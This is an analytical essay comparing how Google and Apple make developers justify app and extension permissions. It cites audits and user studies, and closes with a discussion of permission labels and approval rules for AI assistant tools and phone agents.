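The audit also covered whether extensions needed the permissions they did use. The researchers judged a permission unjustified if the code never used it, or if leading extensions of the same kind offered the same main function without it. By this standard, cookie access was unjustified in 39 of the 50 extensions that requested it. The researchers suspected that developers wanted cookie data for its commercial value, but did not trace what the extensions did with it.

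They were much more lenient about access to websites. They judged this access unjustified for only 14 of the 67 extensions that could insert code into a wide range of pages. This suggests that many popular extensions need broad access, but the test was loose because the researchers did not specify how many competitors had to manage without a permission before they counted it as unnecessary.

The shares of extensions with unused permissions in 2019 (59.2%) and 2025 (36.84%) are not directly comparable, because the two studies looked at very different groups. The 2019 study covered most of the store, including thousands of extensions that hardly anyone used. The 2025 audit covered only the most popular extensions, whose developers are more likely to have the time and money to remove unused permissions. Popular extensions also tend to do more. About 17% of those in the audit requested access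 to cookies, compared with about 5% of the whole store in 2024.

The software differed too. Silva and colleagues, for example, had a specific way to detect the use of activeTab, which may have reduced false alarms. By 2025 most of the extensions had also moved to Manifest V3, a newer format that Google began accepting in January 2021. Having to revise their manifests gave developers an occasion to remove old permissions, regardless of the store's rule.

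### Fewer requests for cookies, but not for all sites

Counting the extensions that request a permission is easier than counting those that need it. Duo Labs' *Can You Dig It?* introduced CRXcavator, a free service for checking extensions, and mentioned a scan of more than 120,000 extensions and apps. SecurityWeek's *New Service From Cisco’s Duo Labs Analyzes Chrome Extensions* dates the scan to January 2019, nine months before the rule took effect. Lifehacker reported that the scan found 35% could read the user's data on any website.

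Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*, collected the manifests of 119,152 Chrome extensions in March 2024. Of these, 35.3% had broad access; the 35.2% they report also includes Firefox extensions. They also counted requests for permission to access cookies and observe web requests, which can be compared with the numbers Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues found in December 2019.

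| Share of Chrome extensions requesting | 2019 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all sites | 35% (January) | 35.3% |
| Cookies | 14.0% (December) | 4.8% |
| Observing web requests | 11.5% (December) | 5.6% |

The share of extensions with access to all sites appears not to have changed in five years, though the definitions may not match exactly. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes searched the whole manifest and included extensions that could read only encrypted sites or only unencrypted ones, which added 1.4 percentage points. Duo Labs counted Chrome apps along with extensions, and apps made up about 11% of the combined total in the data Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues collected. If Duo's scan had a similar proportion of apps and none of them had access to all sites, the share among extensions alone would have been about 39%. The share may therefore have fallen modestly, but not by much unless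 Duo defined access very differently.

Requests for cookies, by contrast, fell by about two thirds. Some of this may be a difference in counting, since Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues included optional permissions and Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes seem to have looked only at the main list. Requests to observe web traffic probably also fell because Manifest V3 stopped extensions from using that access to block or change traffic. That doesn't explain the fall for cookies, which remained available in the new format.

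These figures fit a store that is better at catching unused permissions than overly broad ones. In December 2019, 64% of the extensions that requested the cookies permission didn't use it, and a simple code search could have found most of them. To reduce access to all sites, however, a reviewer has to decide whether each extension could work with less. Requests for the cookies permission had changed little by the second scan, so most of the fall must have come after mid-2020. That timing is consistent with Vincent's remark in February 2020 that Google was stepping up enforcement of the rule.

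But the rule may not have caused the decline. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, tracked the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and found high turnover. By the end, 52% of the extensions they had seen were gone, and Google had taken down 79% of those. Many extensions are near-copies. If a few large families of copies requested the cookies permission, Google could have sharply reduced the number of extensions requesting it by removing those families for spam, even if no developer had chosen to request less.

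The only later count, an undated scan by Extension Auditor, is hard to interpret. It found that 11.3% of 226,550 active extensions requested access to all sites, about a third of the 2024 share, while 4.3% requested access to cookies, close to the 4.8% in 2024. Since the cookie share hardly changed, the scan probably counted site access differently, for instance by leaving out the part of the manifest that inserts scripts into pages. No study from 2026 seems to have tested whether extensions need the permissions they request.

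### Comparison with similar extensions

A search of the code can't show that a feature would work with less access, but other extensions sometimes can. If dozens of extensions do the same job without a permission, the one that requests it probably doesn't need it. *Apples and Oranges*, a 2015 study with two co-authors from Google, turned this idea into an automatic method:

1. Software groups extensions that appear to do the same thing, using information the store already has, such as categories and lists of related items.
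2. It works out which permissions are normal in each group.
3. It scores each extension by how unusual its permissions are for its group, and flags those above a chosen threshold.

Suppose 50 extensions change the colours of websites, and two of them request the user's browsing history. The method would flag those two because the other 48 don't request it, even if the code of the two did read the history. The researchers tried the method on 44,000 Chrome extensions and more than a million Android apps. By 2015, both of Google's stores had used it to pick out programs with suspicious permissions. The rule that each extension must have a single purpose helps the method, because an extension that does five unrelated things has no obvious group to be compared with.

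The method may miss an excessive request if most similar extensions make it. For example, the popular design for the translation extension mentioned earlier monitors every page the user visits. If most translation extensions work that way, the method will treat that access as normal and may flag none of them.

The comparison can also be unfair to an extension with a new feature, which will look unusual simply because no other extension offers it. And the researchers designed the method for careless developers, not malicious ones. A dishonest developer could present an extension as an ad blocker, since ad blockers normally have broad access. The comparison is therefore better for choosing which developers to question than for deciding which to refuse. A reviewer could ask, for example, why this extension needs the browsing history when 48 others don't.

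### Removed extensions that came back

Moreno and colleagues instead used similarity to find extensions that had returned to the store after Google removed them. Their software compared the manifests and behaviour of extensions in the store with those of extensions Google had removed for breaking its policies. In March 2024 it found 17,021 published extensions that closely resembled removed ones, and 86% of these were identical or nearly identical copies. About 11% came from developers who had already had an extension removed. Google eventually removed many offending extensions, but often months or years after they appeared.

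This reflects badly on the review in general, because recognizing a copy of something Google has already rejected should be easier than judging whether a feature needs a permission. It is weaker evidence about permissions specifically. In the groups that the researchers examined by hand, 83% of the extensions replaced the new-tab page, and others were spam or had no content. Google's labels for removed extensions separate malware from policy violations but don't show how many broke the rule on permissions.

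The 17,021 are also only suspected violations. The researchers reviewed 180 by hand and reported them to Google. Close resemblance to a rejected extension can be especially misleading for the permissions rule, because a developer may comply fully by deleting one unnecessary permission, which leaves the new version almost identical to the old one.

Researchers could use the archive behind this study to check whether unused permissions became less common, which the other measurements leave open. It contains 902,532 versions of 366,617 extensions, and Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues have published their scanning software, so the same scan could be run on versions from each year. The results would also show whether developers removed the cookies permission from extensions that stayed in the store, or whether it disappeared mainly because Google took the extensions down. The archive starts in March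 2020, after the rule and the form, so researchers would need older copies from elsewhere to measure what the rule changed.

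## Apple's reasons shown to users and reasons chosen from a list

Chrome extension developers write their reasons for Google's reviewers, and users never see them. Apple's App Store collects reasons in two ways. If an app needs access to something like the camera or the user's location, the developer writes a sentence that appears in the permission prompt, and a reviewer can reject the app if the sentence is too vague. For certain programming functions that don't trigger a prompt, the developer picks a reason from Apple's list and puts its code in a file that software can read. Several experiments have tested how users respond to the sentences, but there is much less evidence on whether the reasons picked from the list are true.

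### A sentence in the permission prompt

Apple calls the sentence a purpose string. The operating system displays the prompt and inserts the developer's text, as Apple's *Protected resources* explains. Apple's *Write clear purpose strings*, a talk by a member of the app review team, gives the example of a navigation app that recommends scenic routes. Its purpose string is "To use location", which would not pass review. The talk suggests saying that the app uses the location to recommend a route and give turn-by-turn directions.

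Reviewers try the app as a new user would and read each prompt when it appears. They want the string to explain specifically how the app will use the data and to include an example. Apple asked for both in a rejection that a developer posted in its forum under the title *Submission Rejected*. An overlong string may still pass, though Apple advises against it.

A missing string is easier to catch than a vague one. According to Apple's *Resolving the Privacy-Sensitive Data App Rejection*, published in 2016, an app shuts down if it tries to reach protected data without a string, and reviewers reject apps that lack one. Software also checks for the strings at upload, but it can't detect whether an app ever runs the code that asks for access. Nutrient, which supplies ready-made code for annotating documents, tells developers that they need camera and microphone strings even if they turn off image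 and sound annotations, but that "something generic" will do because users won't see the text. Apple advises developers to remove code that refers to data the app doesn't need, but they can't always do that with another company's library.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also limit access to user data. An app should ask only for data relevant to its core functionality and, where possible, use a picker instead of requesting access to all the user's photos or contacts. It may not pressure people into unnecessary consent, for example by demanding microphone access before letting them upload a photo. If a user refuses to share their location, the app should, where possible, offer an alternative such as typing an address. Developers generally need further consent before they use data for a new purpose.

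However, developers don't have to explain in the purpose string why a picker would not be enough, as they do in Google's form for photo access. Apple's reviewers have to notice for themselves when a picker would be enough.

The string might also omit where the data goes. Apple's guidelines separately require an app to disclose that it shares personal data with other companies, including AI companies, and to get the user's explicit permission. In *iOS App Review*, a forum post, a developer describes repeated rejections over an AI feature. Apple objected that the app did not clearly explain what data it sent, identify who received it and ask permission first.

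### A code from Apple's list

Some functions reveal small facts about a phone, such as how much storage is free or when the phone last started up. Each fact is harmless alone, but a company that combines enough of them can recognize the same phone in different apps. Apple forbids this practice, called fingerprinting, even when the user has allowed an app to track them. It can't block the functions, because ordinary apps need them. MacRumors' *Apple Developers Required to Justify Use of Some APIs in Latest Move* (2023) noted that one of them, UserDefaults, stores users' preferences.

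Apple requires developers to declare why they use these functions, which it calls "required reason APIs". In *List of APIs that require declared reasons now available* (2023), Apple announced that it would notify developers about missing reasons from that autumn. Since 1 May 2024, Apple's upload site has refused apps that use the functions without declaring a reason, according to Apple's *Describing use of required reason API*.

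Developers give the reason in a privacy manifest, a separate file from the one that holds the purpose strings. Apple's *Privacy manifest files* lists the manifest's four main entries: whether the app tracks users, which internet domains it uses for tracking, what types of data it collects, and its reasons for using the listed functions. Libraries that use the functions need their own privacy manifests.

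An app that saves videos might first check that the phone has room for them. WWDC Notes' *Get started with privacy manifests*, a summary of an Apple talk, gives this kind of check as an approved reason for reading the free space. The developer would enter the code E174.1, and under that code the app generally may not send the information off the device.

| | Purpose string | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
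| Covers | Data behind a permission prompt, such as location | Functions that could help identify a phone, such as reading free storage |
| Example | The app uses the location to recommend a route and give directions | E174.1, to check for space before saving a file |
| Written for | Users and reviewers | Apple and its software |
| Check at upload | Whether the string is there | Whether a code is there |
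| Check in review | Whether the string is specific and gives an example | Apple requires the code to be accurate but describes no test of this |

Apple's written rules are stricter for the codes than for the sentences. A developer may use the data only for the declared reasons, which must fit the app's features as users see them. If no code fits, the developer can ask Apple to approve a new reason, if the use benefits users. But a dishonest developer can choose a false reason from the list, as with Google's lists of permitted uses, and Apple would then have to find out what the app really does with the data.

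The list can also make honest developers give poor answers. In *Complience with Apples Required Reason API*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer traced one of Apple's objections to a plugin that read the phone's free space. The app never used the result, so the developer could not truthfully declare any of the approved reasons. The solution was to change the plugin, but entering a false code would have been easier.

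Other developers copy their codes from the maker of their tools. Microsoft's *Apple privacy manifest* tells everyone who builds an iPhone app with .NET MAUI, a Microsoft toolkit, to declare the same three codes, because the toolkit itself calls the functions those codes cover. These declarations may be accurate, but like the answers Truecaller wrote for other developers, they give Apple almost no information about the particular app.

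### How users respond to a stated reason

In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) tested purpose strings on iPhone prompts while the strings were still optional. Xu summarizes the experiment in a class presentation, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*. The 568 participants saw a screenshot of one request with an explanation and one without. They approved 74% of the requests with an explanation and 66% of those without, a relative increase of 12%, which is the same figure Wang and colleagues cite from earlier research.

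Participants also saw a request from an invented app called Party Planner, with one of 14 purpose strings. They rated some strings better than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly between the strings. Xu concluded that people usually don't care about the content of the strings or don't understand it.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. If each participant saw one of the 14 strings, about 41 people saw each. With groups that small, two strings would have had to differ by around 20 percentage points to stand out from chance, while having any explanation made a difference of only eight points. The experiment makes it unlikely that wording has a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

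Tan and colleagues also found that only 19% of the apps in their sample that requested access had purpose strings. Of the 30 iPhone developers they asked, 17 knew about the strings and seven had used them. Apple has since made the strings compulsory.

Most later studies also found that reasons increase approval. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) found that explaining Android permission requests made people more likely to agree, especially when the app gave the explanation upfront. In a 30-day study of Android users, participants refused explained requests about half as often as unexplained ones. The explanations may not account for the whole difference, because developers who explain their requests may also make more reasonable ones, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other factors.

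Some evidence suggests that a reason's content matters too. Elbitar later worked on a study of how more than 9,500 popular Android apps word and design their requests. According to CISPA, the German research centre where Elbitar works, people who understood why an app needed access felt better informed and more in control, and both feelings made them more likely to approve. So a developer can expect more approvals for "Please allow access to your storage to attach photos to your posts" than for a bare statement that the app needs storage.

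But another experiment found that reasons did not play a significant role in people's choices about sharing their location. It used requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. Each request came with a good reason, an uninformative reason, a reason that mentioned advertising, or no reason. People were significantly more willing to share their location with the news and ride-sharing apps than with the wallpaper app, which had no use for it.

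I would expect both results if people mostly ask themselves whether a request suits the app.

A ride-sharing app passes that test with or without an explanation, but a sentence of explanation can help when the connection is less obvious. Users can do this part of a reviewer's job reasonably well. It resembles the first of Google's five questions about texts and calls, which is whether an average user would understand the request. Users can't tell whether the stated reason is true or whether the developer could have managed with less access.

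### Tracking prompts that passed review

Since iOS 14.5, an iPhone app must ask permission before it tracks a user for advertising, and the developer supplies a purpose string for that prompt too. In *ATTention Please!*, Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues compared the strings of 4,000 App Store apps with Apple's guidelines. They judged that 41% of the apps followed the guidelines, 53% broke them and 6% did not clearly describe the purpose.

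Some strings offered coupons or rewards, which Apple forbids. Others used terms that few users know, such as "IDFA", an identifier that advertisers use to recognize a device. One used the phrase "provide you with a better experience throughout the app", which is very similar to an example of what not to write in Apple's talk on purpose strings. The labels depend on the researchers' reading of the guidelines, but a string this close to Apple's bad example should have been easy for a reviewer to catch.

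Many developers had evidently not written their own text, since the 4,000 apps had only 1,605 different strings between them.

Mohamed and colleagues then showed 114 iPhone users working mock-ups of real apps. Each person saw one type of string and rated their likely response from 1 (likely to allow tracking) to 5 (likely to refuse). The average was between 4.4 and 4.7 for every type, with no significant difference between them. But the strings affected what people believed. Those who saw a misleading string rated their chance of getting better features at 2.1 out of 5 if they allowed tracking and 1.3 if they refused. A bad reason can therefore mislead people without changing their decision, at least when nearly everyone already wants to refuse.

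Even when a string met the guidelines, about a quarter of the people who saw it found part of it vague. Participants also tended to think that refusing would protect data such as their email address, but at the time it only stopped the phone from sharing the advertising identifier.

The researchers suggested that Apple write a set of approved texts for developers to choose from and allow only minor changes. This would make the tracking prompt more like the reason codes and stop developers from promising coupons, but Apple would still have to check that the chosen text matched what the app did.

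### Privacy manifests on the Apple Vision Pro

*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) reports on 324 free apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Apple doesn't let outside software control the headset, so the researchers built a device that acted as a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard, and used small motors to press the buttons. They explored each app for up to 20 minutes, recorded the data it sent over the internet, and compared the data with the developer's declarations.

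Only 84 of the apps had a privacy manifest. All 84 declared reason codes, but only 30 declared what data they collected. Xiong and colleagues concluded that most developers treat the manifest as a formality to satisfy Apple's rule on functions. That seems right, since Apple blocks uploads that lack a required code. But many developers probably created the file only when Apple demanded a code, which would partly explain why all 84 had codes. Some of the 54 apps that declared no data may have collected none.

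The researchers found violations in 41 of the 84 apps:

- **Tracking.** In 23 apps, the manifest stated that the app did not track users, but the app sent data to domains the researchers classed as trackers.
- **Missing declarations.** The other 18 apps left out a tracking domain or a type of data that they sent.

These violations concern the entries on tracking and data collection. They do not show that any reason code was false. The researchers looked at internet traffic, whereas a reason code explains why an app calls a function on the device, and that call may never produce traffic.

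Even the tracking violations are debatable. The domains included Mixpanel and Amplitude, which measure how people use apps. Apple's definition of tracking depends on how the data is used, such as whether a company combines it with other companies' data for advertising, and traffic alone may not reveal that. However, Apple validated and reproduced the study's findings. The researchers found contact details for the developers of 119 apps with violations of any kind, including violations in privacy policies and store labels, and received ten replies. Two developers agreed to improve their disclosures, while four disputed the findings or how the researchers classified the data.

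Apple's rules also give developers a reason to omit tracking domains from their declarations. If a user has refused tracking, the system blocks the app's requests to any tracking domain the developer has declared. Without independent checks, a developer who omits a domain may keep receiving data from those users that an honest developer would lose.

### Testing reasons chosen from a list

The closest test of whether developers choose true reasons from Apple's lists is a study of privacy labels, the summaries of data use on an app's store page. Developers fill these in by choosing from 32 kinds of data and six purposes, such as analytics or advertising, and Apple states that it has not verified the answers. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps, recorded the data they sent, and used software to infer its purpose from the traffic and other information about the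 app.

The researchers found that the labels of 3,423 apps, or 67%, did not match the apps' behaviour. Most of these apps left some data out of their labels entirely, but 1,628 gave a purpose that conflicted with the one the researchers inferred, and 677 gave some purposes but left out others. An app could have more than one kind of error. The researchers deliberately chose apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store. Some of the inferred purposes could also be wrong.

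Much of the problem came from libraries. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides that library makers wrote to help developers fill in their labels, and found 14 wrong, incomplete or vague. Flurry, an analytics library, collected precise location from 76 apps, but its guide left location out of the data to declare, so a developer who followed it would have published a false label. Reason codes copied from a toolkit could be wrong in the same way, although Apple requires each library to declare its own.

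Researchers could directly test whether apps comply with some of the codes. For E174.1, they could fill a test phone until it had an unusual amount of free space, run apps that declare only that code, and search the apps' traffic for that number. A match would be strong evidence that an app had broken the condition against sending the information off the device. Finding no match would prove less, because a developer could disguise the number before sending it.

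## What separates the rules that worked from those that did not

By Google's count, the number of apps with access to texts and call logs fell by 98% after the rule it announced in October 2018. The share of extensions with access to all sites hardly changed after the Chrome rule, which took effect a year later. Google ran both stores, made developers in both justify their requests, and threatened to remove offenders from both, so the demand for reasons can't explain the difference on its own.

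### The cases side by side

In the table, "If nobody acts" gives the default answer: what happens when the developer does nothing and no reviewer looks at the request.

| Rule | Who gives the reason | Form of the reason | If nobody acts | Narrower alternative | Proof | Check after approval | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts and calls (Google Play) | Developer | Permitted-use list | Google removes the app | Reviewers consider whether one exists | Video, test account | New form, if the developer reports a new use | 98% fewer apps with access |
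| Gmail and Drive | Developer | Permitted types of program, plus free text | Access ends, sometimes late | Developer explains why it is not enough | Video | Yearly security test, not a test of need | None published |
| Loan apps (Google Play) | Nobody | No reason accepted | The app keeps its access | Borrower chooses what to share | Lender's licence in some countries | Removals after outside reports | 43% of approved apps broke the ban |
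| Chrome extensions | Developer | Free text | The extension keeps its access | In the rule, but not on the form | Written reason | Periodic rechecks | All-sites access about the same, cookie requests down two thirds |
| Apple's permission prompts | Developer | Free text, shown to users | An app with no text shuts down | Reviewers have to spot it | Reviewer tries the app | None described | 53% of tracking prompts broke the guidelines |
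| Apple's reason codes | Developer | Apple's list | Apple refuses the upload | Not part of the declaration | None | None described | All 84 manifests studied had codes, truth untested |

None of these was a controlled experiment, because Google and Apple applied each rule to every program it covered, leaving no similar group without it. The results also measure different things, and the most impressive one, the 98% fall, is a number that Google chose to publish. MyBroadband's *Google cracks down on malicious Android apps* (2020) overstated it as a fall in apps with unnecessary access, but Google (2020) had counted all apps with access, including any with a good use for the data.

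### Testing the explanations

Whether a rule worked may depend on how many cases a reviewer has to judge. When a developer gave up the text or call-log permissions, Google had nothing to decide, whereas the Chrome rule requires a judgment on every permission in every extension. The number of programs affected doesn't explain the difference. Figures from 2016 suggest that between 73,000 and 246,000 apps asked for text or call-log permissions. The Chrome Web Store had about 136,000 extensions in December 2019, of which perhaps 48,000 could read every site. The loan-app ban did badly even though it covered far fewer programs than either rule.

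Reviewers can judge a stated use more easily when they can compare it with a short list of permitted uses. But lenders had no permitted uses, and many kept the permissions anyway. It is also unclear whether the list for text messages had to be short. It grew from nine exceptions to fifteen by 2024, and Google could show whether the additions let many apps back in by publishing an updated count.

A ready substitute can't have been enough to make a rule work either. Chrome developers had activeTab, which gives access to one page when the user clicks, and lenders could let borrowers choose which files to share. Some developers also complied with the rule on texts without having a substitute. Timely, for example, dropped its call-tracking feature. A substitute mainly reduces what users lose when the store refuses access.

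That leaves refusal by default and credible removal, which fit the cases best. Under the rule on text messages, Bankhead threatened to remove apps whose developers had not filed a form, and software can find these apps without anyone judging the developer's reasons. Google also threatened to remove extensions, but an extension kept its access until a reviewer established that it could work with less.

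On paper, the loan-app ban was stricter than either rule. In practice, approval was the default, because an app kept its permissions unless somebody checked. Adding a national ban without a check made no consistent difference. Nigeria, the Philippines and Pakistan also forbid lenders to read contacts, while Indonesia has no such ban. *The Cost of Convenience* found that approved apps in Indonesia broke Google's rule more often than those in Nigeria, about as often as those in the Philippines and less often than those in Pakistan.

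I can't separate the effect of refusing by default from the effect of threatening removal in these cases, because the rule on texts had both and the weaker rules had neither in any dependable form. The two may be inseparable even in principle, since refusing by default has little effect on apps already in the store unless the store is prepared to remove them.

In October 2018 Google wrote that it had "always required" Google Play developers to request only what their apps needed. Under that general rule, as Taylor and Martinovic found, the average number of dangerous permissions per app had been rising. Google then added a specific rule with a form and a deadline, and access to the data it covered collapsed. The store and the company were the same, but from 1 November 2018 Google also required app updates to be built for Android 8.0 or later, which gave many developers a separate reason to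 revise their apps.

Elsewhere in the store, excess permissions remain common. The apps that Liao and Xing flagged in 2026 had 3,497 unused permissions of 113 kinds. Some were obsolete, and others were system-level permissions that most apps aren't eligible for. These requests often give the developer nothing, which suggests that nobody had cleaned up the manifest.

Neglect may also help explain Chrome's slow start. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that 60% of extensions had never been updated, so many developers may never have seen the form. But old extensions can't account for the lack of change by 2024. The paper also found that developers added about 2,700 extensions a month between July 2020 and February 2023, or roughly 83,000 in all, and that the store had 124,000 at the end. Even if half of the new extensions had disappeared, the rest would have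 made up a third of the store, and their developers had all faced the form. If these newer extensions had asked for access to all sites half as often as older ones did, the share of all extensions asking for it would have dropped from 35% to about 29%, but it was still 35.3% in March 2024.

Requests for cookies did fall over the same years, under the same rule and form. If the rule caused the drop, it worked where software could easily detect violations.

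### A warning that required no answer

The nearest thing to a test of the demand for reasons is a Google project that didn't make one. *Apples and Oranges* had proposed in 2015 that stores tell developers which permissions similar programs manage without. Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*, describe how Google began doing this in August 2017:

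1. Software finds 150 to 200 apps that do much the same job, using their descriptions and data on which apps users look at together.
2. It picks out any permission that the app requests but almost none of the others do. The threshold was 1% of similar apps at first, and 3% from September 2018.
3. The developer sees a warning alongside the results of Google's automated tests. It names the permission and says how few similar apps use it.
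4. The developer keeps or removes the permission. If it stays, the warning can return with the next version.

Google's *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020) stresses that the developer makes "the final call". The warning still put some pressure on developers by mentioning that unnecessary permissions could affect an app's visibility in the store.

By February 2019 Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps about 28,446 permissions. The developers then removed 5,725 of those permissions, or 20%. Google described the result in its post as "nearly 60%", which is the share of apps that dropped at least one permission, whether or not the warning had named it. That share is 11,289 apps, and since only 5,725 of the named permissions were removed, at least 5,564 of these apps must have kept every permission they were warned about.

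The study also followed two groups of apps whose developers got no warning.

| Group | Apps | Dropped at least one permission | Permissions dropped per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, no warning | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions, no warning | Over a million | 9% | 0.3 |

The group with unusual permissions is the fairer comparison, but Google's post doesn't mention it. Almost half of those apps dropped a permission without prompting. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the warning led 14 in every 100 apps to drop a permission they would otherwise have kept.

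The warned and unwarned developers may have differed in other ways, because Google did not assign the warnings at random. The unwarned developers were those who didn't receive the test report at all. Developers who do receive it may update their apps more often or take more care, and either habit would lead to more removals. The two groups did have a similar mix of popular and unpopular apps.

Only half of the removals of warned permissions came within three months, and about 30% took ten or more versions of the app. A developer who drops a permission ten versions later may have had a reason other than the warning. The last few months of the study also overlapped with the rule on texts and calls.

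Developers removed the permission to list the accounts on a phone in 65% of the cases where they were warned about it, but the camera permission in only 7%. I suspect the warning worked best on permissions that apps no longer used, and that developers kept the camera permission because some feature used it. They may have been right to keep it, since an app can have a good feature that its competitors lack. The method also misses unnecessary permissions that similar apps share, and the warnings reached only a small part of the store.

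### What the demand for reasons adds

Peddinti and colleagues' results show that some developers will give up permissions without having to justify them and without a threat of removal. The effect was small compared with the fall in access to texts and calls. But we can't attribute the whole difference to the demand for reasons, because the rule on texts also took access away from developers who gave no reason.

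Most of that fall probably came from developers who dropped the permissions or never replied, rather than from reviewers rejecting their reasons. A properly enforced flat ban would have cut access at least as much, but it would also have shut out KDE Connect, Tasker and the budgeting apps. On this evidence, the reasons were mainly useful for deciding who could keep access, and the refusals of KDE Connect and Ugly Mugs show that Google did not always decide well.

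A demand for reasons might still reduce requests in two other ways. Having to write a reason could make a developer notice that they don't have one. This seems to have happened with the iPhone plugin described earlier, which read the phone's free space for no purpose that fitted Apple's list, but that is a single case. The form could also deter developers because it is a nuisance to fill in, whatever they write on it.

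Interviews with extension developers give some support to the nuisance theory. In 2024, Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues had 17 developers work on sample extensions for the study *I have no idea how to make it safer*. The researchers had planted unneeded permissions in the manifests, and the developers could change anything before a pretend publication. Only eight spotted an unneeded permission of the ordinary kind, and six suggested narrowing the access to websites. One developer missed the planted permissions despite having said they were careful about permissions because these could affect how long the review took. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that developers may limit permissions only to make review easier.

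This is a small group in an artificial setting, but it suggests a weakness in relying on written reasons, since a developer who doesn't recognize an excessive permission can justify it in good faith. Burdensome review can also lead developers to evade it. Another participant found review too slow for the business, so they submitted updates only once a year and broke store policy by loading most of the extension's code from a website.

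Google could settle much of this with an experiment, and Peddinti and colleagues suggested testing different versions of the warning. Google could randomly divide developers whose apps have an unusual permission into three groups. The first would get the existing warning. The second would also have to write a reason, and Google would accept any reason they gave. The third would have to write a reason that a reviewer could refuse. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of writing a reason, and comparing the second and third would show what the risk of refusal adds. Google would also need to check whether the developers who dropped the permission had switched to a narrower method, lost a feature, or found another way to get the same data.

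## Reasons for access in today's AI tools and agents

AI companies have started asking for written reasons too. Developers may have to give them when offering a tool to an AI assistant, and some agents write a short reason when asking to go beyond their usual limits. These reasons often serve a different purpose from the ones app stores require. In OpenAI's directory, for example, developers mainly have to show that a tool's description is correct, not that anybody needs the tool.

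### Labels on tools

An AI assistant uses outside services through tools, each of which does a particular job, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting assistants to these tools. A service runs an MCP server, which gives the assistant a list of tools and carries out the assistant's requests. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, each run a directory of these servers and review developers' submissions.

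OpenAI requires three labels on every tool, stating whether it only reads data, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it reaches the public internet or people outside the user's account. OpenAI's *Plugins* asks developers for "a detailed justification for each". The table applies the definitions in OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* to four common tools.

| Tool | Only reads | Can do something irreversible | Reaches outside a private account |
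|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user's mailbox | Yes | No | No |
| Search the web | Yes | No | Yes |
| Save a draft email | No | No | No |
| Send an email to a stranger | No | Yes | Yes |

These labels describe what a tool changes and where it reaches, but not how much it reads, so the mailbox search looks harmless even though it could expose years of private mail. Google's rules on texts, call logs and Gmail were largely about what apps could read.

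The written justification is also narrow. The developer explains why each label matches what the tool does and, for a destructive tool, what can't be undone and under what conditions. A tool that deletes every file in an account could pass if its developer labelled it honestly. OpenAI does require that a plugin, its name for a listing, request only the permissions it needs to work, and it bars tools from collecting the whole conversation "just in case". But under its guidance, developers use the written justification to explain their labels, not to show that they meet these rules.

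Within that limit, the reasons are fairly easy to check. Developers must supply test prompts with the expected responses, and a demo account if users have to sign in, so a reviewer can compare the label, the reason and the tool's behaviour. A good explanation doesn't excuse a wrong label. If a server labels a tool as able to make changes, a developer who calls it "functionally read-only" on the form must still correct the label and rescan the server. A developer whose rejection is quoted in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post in OpenAI's forum, was told to base each justification on the tool's actual behaviour.

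The amount of writing may be a bigger problem. Another forum post, *MCP submission blocked*, describes filling in a justification for every tool and every label. GitHub's official server has more than 90 tools, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), so three labels each would mean over 270 justifications. A form that long gives developers a strong incentive to paste in stock answers, as Truecaller's customers could on Google's form.

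Anthropic also requires labels, but its checklist for developers doesn't mention a written reason for them. Missing labels account for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's help pages. Anthropic relies more on rules about how developers build their tools. It rejects any tool that combines reading with writing, so developers have to split it, which lets users allow one without the other. It also refuses servers that transfer money, whatever the reason. Software scans every submission, but reviewers test each tool by hand only on servers Anthropic selects for closer review.

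A tool's labels help determine when a user has to approve its use. Depending on the settings, Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without asking each time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive. A developer who labelled a deletion tool as read-only could therefore remove a warning that users need.

OpenAI keeps checking labels after approval. It periodically fetches each server's list of tools and holds back new or changed ones until they pass automated checks. Without this safeguard, if a server added a tool for deleting whole projects, an agent could use it immediately without the user's knowledge. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* found this gap in almost all the programs that connect agents to these servers.

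However, OpenAI checks only the tool's definition. The tool runs on the developer's server, where changes take effect before any scan. Lei and colleagues got a rule-breaking update past Google Play's review, but Google at least had a copy of the app to examine. A developer in OpenAI's directory could change what a tool does with the user's data without changing the tool's name, description or labels.

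### Google Play's ban on agents that control the screen

Google Play gives most developers of phone agents no chance to justify letting an agent act on its own through accessibility services, which can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* forbids ordinary apps from using these services to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute" actions. Google explained that apps that do this could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, or act without the user's knowledge.

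The ban doesn't cover automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. An app may silence the phone whenever its owner arrives at work, but it may not decide for itself which buttons to press to rearrange a meeting.

Under an exemption, apps whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities may act autonomously if doing so serves that purpose. The developer has to describe a core feature, name the target users and the kinds of disability the app serves, and provide a video. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if some of its users have motor impairments. Google could therefore allow an agent that orders groceries for people who can't use a touchscreen, but ban one that presses the same buttons for the general public.

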